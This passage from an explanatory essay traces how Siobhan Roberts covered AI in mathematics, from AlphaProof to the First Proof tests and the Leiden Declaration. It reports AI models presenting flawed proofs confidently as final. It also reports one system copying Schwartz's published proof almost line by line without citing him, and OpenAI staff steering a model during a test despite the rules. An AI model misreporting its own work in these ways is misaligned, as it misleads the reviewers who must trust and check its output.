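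Trinh and colleagues also claimed, on weaker grounds, that AlphaGeometry approached the level of an average Olympiad gold medallist. The students had to work from ordinary language, while AlphaGeometry received translations that sometimes made the problems easier. Macbeth pointed out in Floris van Doorn's thread *AlphaGeometry* (2024), on a forum for Lean users, that two translations dropped half of an "if and only if" and that another gave away the object contestants had to prove existed. She also thought the test had left out some suitable problems and put the score at "more like 21/32", though she was still impressed. Trinh replied that the comparison with humans was imperfect and regretted that the press had paid it so much attention. Roberts did quote a sceptic, the historian Michael Barany, who doubted that the Olympiad was a meaningful milestone because it tests something very different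 from most mathematicians' creative work.

Roberts (2024) returned to the Olympiad that July in a Times article that carries her byline but is missing from her own list. DeepMind had tried that year's problems with AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry, and its researchers hit a ceremonial gong each time the system solved one. It solved four of the six and scored 28 points, the level of a silver medallist. Gold started at 29, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Roberts told readers that some solutions took up to three days, whereas students had 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. The later technical paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explains that experts had also translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

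This article fits well with the one she wrote about Voevodsky nine years earlier. Language models make things up, but Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so AlphaProof could practise on its own and learn from the proofs that passed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped judge the solutions, told Roberts that computers still had "quite a long way to go" before they could do research-level mathematics, although a useful research tool couldn't be far off. He was right about the tool, but by February 2026, less than two years later, AI was solving research-level questions in the First Proof test. Several models had already solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, so the 2024 scores are now only of historical interest.

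### Was Szegedy right?

By the end of 2026 Szegedy's forecast looked very good. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, The Washington Post reported. In July Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which concerned maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. If a number called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, such a map can be reversed near any point, and the conjecture was that it could also be reversed overall. According to Fortune (2026), the counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so there is no way to tell which of them a result came from.

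Szegedy's forecast was about solving problems, and AI had settled two questions that the best mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. It is harder to say whether AI is as reliable. Early in 2026 Tao described its record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In the summer of breakthroughs that *The Washington Post* reported, Fortune still wrote of the "supermathematician" as something that language models might eventually become. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's successes into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, but the second group would include much of what good human mathematicians publish. Szegedy's forecast didn't cover choosing which questions are worth asking.

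Critics often treated Roberts's article as more excited than it was. Two days after it came out, Horgan (2023) summed up its theme in *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* as "Artificial intelligence is invading math!" A Boston Review essay later listed the headline among predictions that machines were about to surpass human mathematicians. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) cited the article in a footnote on popular reporting that might exaggerate the importance of automated methods to open questions.

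Dean and Naibo made a serious argument from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether the usual axioms prove it. They added that AI's successes so far had come from brute-force search, and only on statements that could be established by finding a suitable finite object, such as the Jacobian counterexample. But in the autumn of 2025, Quanta Magazine reported, the UCLA mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to help prove that a method for finding the lowest point of certain functions always reaches it, a question open since 1983. No single example could prove that, because the claim covers infinitely many functions. The general limit still holds, but as Dean and Naibo acknowledged, finding proofs is hard for people for essentially the same reason, so the limit doesn't show whether people or AI will do better. Over the next three years, the headline that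 worried them proved more accurate than their own expectations.

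## What has she reported about AI and mathematics since 2025, and what has she said herself?

In January 2025 Roberts attended the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Seattle, where 5,444 mathematicians gathered for 3,272 talks. Bryna Kra, the president of the American Mathematical Society, had given the event the official theme "Mathematics in the Age of A.I.", which she meant as a "wake-up call". *In Seattle, a Convergence of 5,444 Mathematical Minds* (2025), Roberts's report for The New York Times, quotes Kra asking what it means to have AI as a co-author.

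The keynote speaker, Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought much less of the technology. He said that "the current state of machine learning is that it sucks", and that nobody could reproduce what a cat can do, never mind a mathematician. He argued that a better approach than large language models would be a system with a mental model of the world, which could predict the consequences of its actions and plan accordingly. He implied that AI would have to match a cat before it could match a mathematician, but language models were solving Olympiad problems six months later and research problems within about a year.

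Roberts also talked to Deirdre Haskell, a logician who directs the Fields Institute in Toronto. Haskell planned to use a proof assistant to build the equivalent of a textbook, a collection of results that AI systems could draw on to produce and verify harder ones. Kenny Banks, an undergraduate who was sorry to have missed all the talks on AI, doubted that computers could find the same things interesting as people do.

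Only about a third of the article is about AI. The rest covers subjects such as dice, crochet and a denim skirt with a pattern from one of Coxeter's illustrations. The print headline was "Numbers Reveal Their Beauty In Music and Art", with no mention of AI, so in early 2025 an editor could still treat AI as a minor part of a mathematics conference.

### A letter to Martin Hairer

A year later, Roberts wrote an article focused on AI, "These Mathematicians Are Putting A.I. to the Test." The Times published it on February 7, 2026, and The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted it under the same title. The article begins with an email from a high-school student to Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who works in Lausanne and London. The student wanted to be a mathematician but feared that AI models would "sooner rather than later" make people like him useless. If a machine is much better than us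 at solving problems, he asked, "doesn't mathematics lose a part of its magic?"

Hairer replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He said language models had become good at made-up problems, but he hadn't seen a plausible example of one coming up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". He mentioned the exchange to Roberts while discussing First Proof, a test of AI that he and ten other mathematicians had just begun. One of their worries was that hype about AI "solving" mathematics would scare off students like this one and research funders.

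Most of the article is an edited conversation, the form Roberts had used in her 2020 article on the Swiss cheese model. She asks five short questions, and four members of the team answer.

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University explained why they had set up their own test. AI companies sometimes paid mathematicians about $5,000 for a benchmark problem. Abouzaid had turned down such an invitation the previous April because he wanted something "broader, independent and public". He also argued that the key step in research is often finding the big question and the right way to approach it. Mathematicians value an answer partly for the new questions it raises, so settling a conjecture can disappoint them if it leaves nothing more to ask.

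Lauren Williams of Harvard University divided research into three parts: finding a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering the smaller questions. First Proof tests only the last part, because it is the easiest to measure. When Williams tried her own problem on a model, it kept presenting a solution as final, flagging a problem and starting again, until it was stuck in a loop.

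Tamara Kolda, who runs the mathematical consultancy MathSci.ai, wanted to know how far AI could go beyond its training data and what it finds online. Her first results were disappointing because the model ignored key information in her question, which she had rewritten to give the model a better chance.

Hairer had noticed that the models explained easy steps at length and hurried past the hard one. He compared the result to a paper by a bad undergraduate who knows the start and end of the argument but not the middle, and who at some point writes "and therefore" and prays. Roberts ended by asking what AI would do for them in their "dream world". Hairer wanted a model he could trust, because checking a confident answer that might be nonsense was "intellectually painful".

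### How First Proof works

Current AI systems are very good at searching the literature and at recognising a known problem in different words. If a model solves a published problem, it is therefore hard to tell whether it worked out the answer or found it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, tried to get round this by using questions that they had answered in their own research but not yet published. The first round went as follows:

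1. Over a few weeks the team tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They dropped a question if the AI turned up an existing answer that they hadn't known about, or if it couldn't restate the question properly.
2. They chose ten, each with a human proof of about five pages or less.
3. On February 5 they published the questions, with the answers in encrypted form.
4. For about a week, anyone could try the questions on any AI system. The system could search the internet, but the people using it couldn't contribute any mathematics.
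5. On February 13 the team released the answers, and mathematicians began to check the attempts.

Most of the questions are hard even to state, but the sixth needs only a network of points joined by lines. Each point is given a number, and each line is given the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A group of points is "light" at the 10 percent level if, whatever numbers are chosen, the squares for lines joining two points in the group add up to no more than 10 percent of the total for all lines.

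Suppose the network has 100 points with a line between every two. The worst numbers to write are 1 on one point of the group, −1 on another, and 0 everywhere else, which gives a total of 200. The lines inside a group of 10 add up to 20, exactly 10 percent, so the group is light. The lines inside a group of 11 add up to 22, so that group is not light. The largest light group at the 10 percent level therefore has 10 percent of the points. First Proof asked whether every network, at every level, has a light group with at least some fixed fraction of the level's share of the points. Answering this takes a proof, because there are infinitely many networks and a computer can't test them all.

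### Two out of ten, or five

The organisers gave the best public models from OpenAI and Google one attempt at each problem. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. The tenth was Kolda's problem, which had confused the AI before she rewrote it, so her earlier disappointment may have been partly due to the wording.

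Kolda described what happened in a guest post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Both models used a published technique that wasn't in her own solution, and neither cited it. Their answers were so alike that she became suspicious, and she had to track down the source herself. Neither success, then, is good evidence that AI can go beyond the literature, which was what she had wanted to measure. An old sketch of Hairer's proof was available in an archived copy of his website, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

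OpenAI did better with an unreleased model that it was still training. The company posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six were probably right. Six days later OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced this to at least five, because experts had found that the proof for the second problem was wrong. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said the model had solved only the ninth and tenth problems at first. It solved the sixth, the one about light groups, after more training, and the fourth two days after that.

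But OpenAI's staff had helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts, and in some cases chose the best of several attempts. Michael Harris, the Columbia mathematician Roberts had quoted in 2023, wrote in his introduction to Kolda's post that this was "strictly against the rules". Williams asked Howlett how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

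The suggestions about strategy are the most serious problem, because choosing an approach is often much of the work. Asking for a clearer explanation matters less, although an expert's question can alert a model to a gap in its argument. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Its five proofs are good evidence that the model could produce correct research mathematics, but weaker evidence that it could do so without human help.

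### The second round

The organisers ran the next test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave ten new problems to four AI systems, which had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were programs built by university teams that called public models many times. Thirty specialists refereed the answers, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them.

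For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best single system got six or seven "basically right", according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten for $117, while the most expensive university system cost $4,799.

Nature reported that the models hadn't matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. This comparison is rather unfair, because the human solutions came from ten groups of specialists, each working in its own field, and few mathematicians could have made a serious start on all ten problems. Three experts on random processes had needed four to five weeks to solve the fifth problem. One AI system solved it within the day by a different route that impressed the referees. No system solved the fourth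 problem, which was in geometry.

The referees were harsher about scholarship. The second problem concerned the Möbius band, which you make by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. He asked the AI systems to prove a version for bands made of triangles that change shape slightly. Three succeeded by adapting his published proof. One followed it line by line in places, including the labels T, B, D and H, and never cited him. Another cited older papers but not his. A reviewer, evidently Schwartz, found that "pretty shocking".

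### Harris on the coverage

Harris liked Roberts's article, though he had long complained about press coverage of AI and mathematics. He wrote in the same introduction that the media for once had the chance to report on a project the industry hadn't sponsored. He named her article first among several whose tone was "markedly different" from that of earlier coverage.

The difference in tone may be due more to the subject than to any change in Roberts. In 2024 she reported on a DeepMind success, and her main sources were the company's researchers. In 2026 they were mathematicians who had written an exam and were unimpressed by the answers. A 2026 post on the blog New Savanna reflected that reaction in its title, *Three mathematicians are not impressed with the ability of AI*. In both years Roberts let the people involved describe their work, and quoted someone with doubts.

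Harris's one complaint was that when he searched for the article online, he kept finding it under another headline, "These Mathematicians Are Trying to Educate A.I." He blamed "some incorrigible editor who completely missed the point", not Roberts. The headline was wrong, since the team wanted to measure the models and had switched off data sharing to avoid training them.

Roberts reported in the article that none of the First Proof authors had ties to AI companies, and the first round had no funding. By June, however, the project had become a non-profit foundation and had accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Abouzaid and colleagues write that this money goes towards creating problems and assessing solutions, and that none of it pays the editors or directors. That is a sensible safeguard, but the project is no longer as separate from the industry as it was when Harris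 praised it.

### Did the models perform "poorly"?

The caption to Hairer's photograph in The Star reads in part, "It takes a human to assess just how poorly they perform." This fairly summarised the organisers' first tests, in which the best public models struggled with many of the questions. But the article came out two days after the questions, before anyone could know how the outside entries would do. Within a week OpenAI had its five probable solutions, so the caption was already out of date about companies' best private models. By June it was out of date about the public ones too.

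The results also became more important. The First Proof questions were mostly small steps towards larger theorems, but the 80-year-old conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May was Paul Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture. It was about how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly the same distance apart. Nine dots in a three-by-three grid, for example, give twelve pairs that are one step apart. Erdős thought that for large numbers of dots, no arrangement would produce many more such pairs than a regular grid. The model used advanced number theory to find less symmetrical patterns that do, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. On August 1 OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions.

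Hairer's remark about new ideas held up for only a few months. That spring Liam Price, who had no formal mathematical training, used ChatGPT to solve another of Erdős's problems, and Nature reported that the strategy surprised specialists. The student who wrote to Hairer had a better sense than he did of how fast things were moving, but few journalists did. In February Howlett had opened his report on First Proof by saying that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians", but by September he was writing *The summer AI ate math*.

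Other parts of Roberts's article have held up well. The June referees, like Hairer, found that AI proofs dwelt on routine steps and rushed the difficult ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Hairer's wish for a model he could trust was still reasonable, since systems were citing papers that didn't contain the results they needed. People still had to assess proofs in June, at least those in ordinary prose, and even a proof assistant can't detect whether the author has borrowed a proof from Schwartz. Neither round of First Proof tested the choice of questions, which Abouzaid considered the most creative part of research.

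### The Leiden Declaration

Roberts shifted her coverage from what AI could prove to who controls it in "As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution", which the Times published on June 2, 2026. The blogger Simanaitis (2026), in *Mathematics, A.I., and the Leiden Declaration Part 1*, names her as the writer and mentions that she talked to the mathematicians over Zoom. The article was about the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a set of recommendations for mathematicians, institutions, governments and industry released the same day.

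The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, where 60 people from ten countries spent a week discussing machines and mathematical research. Sixteen of them then began drafting it, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. By mid-June the declaration had more than 2,300 signatories, The Washington Post reported.

Roberts's New York Times article *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026) describes two of the authors' concerns. Journal editors were receiving a flood of AI-generated papers that looked plausible but were wrong in ways that even mathematicians found hard to spot. The authors also feared that technology companies would steer research towards questions that suit AI rather than those that matter most for understanding, which would put people who can't or won't use the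 technology at a disadvantage.

Roberts quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist of computing at Leiden and one of the authors, who objected that OpenAI had released "a flashy promotional video" for its latest proof but nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing costs. Harris, another author, told her that the industry follows a commercial logic "antithetical to the values of mathematics". *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026) repeats the remark.

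OpenAI had published the proof with commentary from independent mathematicians, so others could check whether the theorem was true. But they couldn't learn how much the result had cost, how many attempts had failed, or how much people had helped. Mathematicians need that information to judge the AI, though not the theorem. Eight days later, the second round of First Proof provided it for OpenAI's public model, including the full prompt and the cost of each answer, between $8 and $16. This suggests that companies can be open about such things when it is a condition of taking part.

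### In her own voice

Roberts says very little about AI in her own voice in these articles. In the Seattle article, she remarks that LeCun "got a bit into the technical weeds". In the First Proof article, she writes of an "oft-hyperbolic narrative" and "the hype", but in a sentence about what the team hoped to achieve, so the words may reflect the team's opinion as much as hers. She makes no statement of her own about AI safety, risk or regulation in either article.
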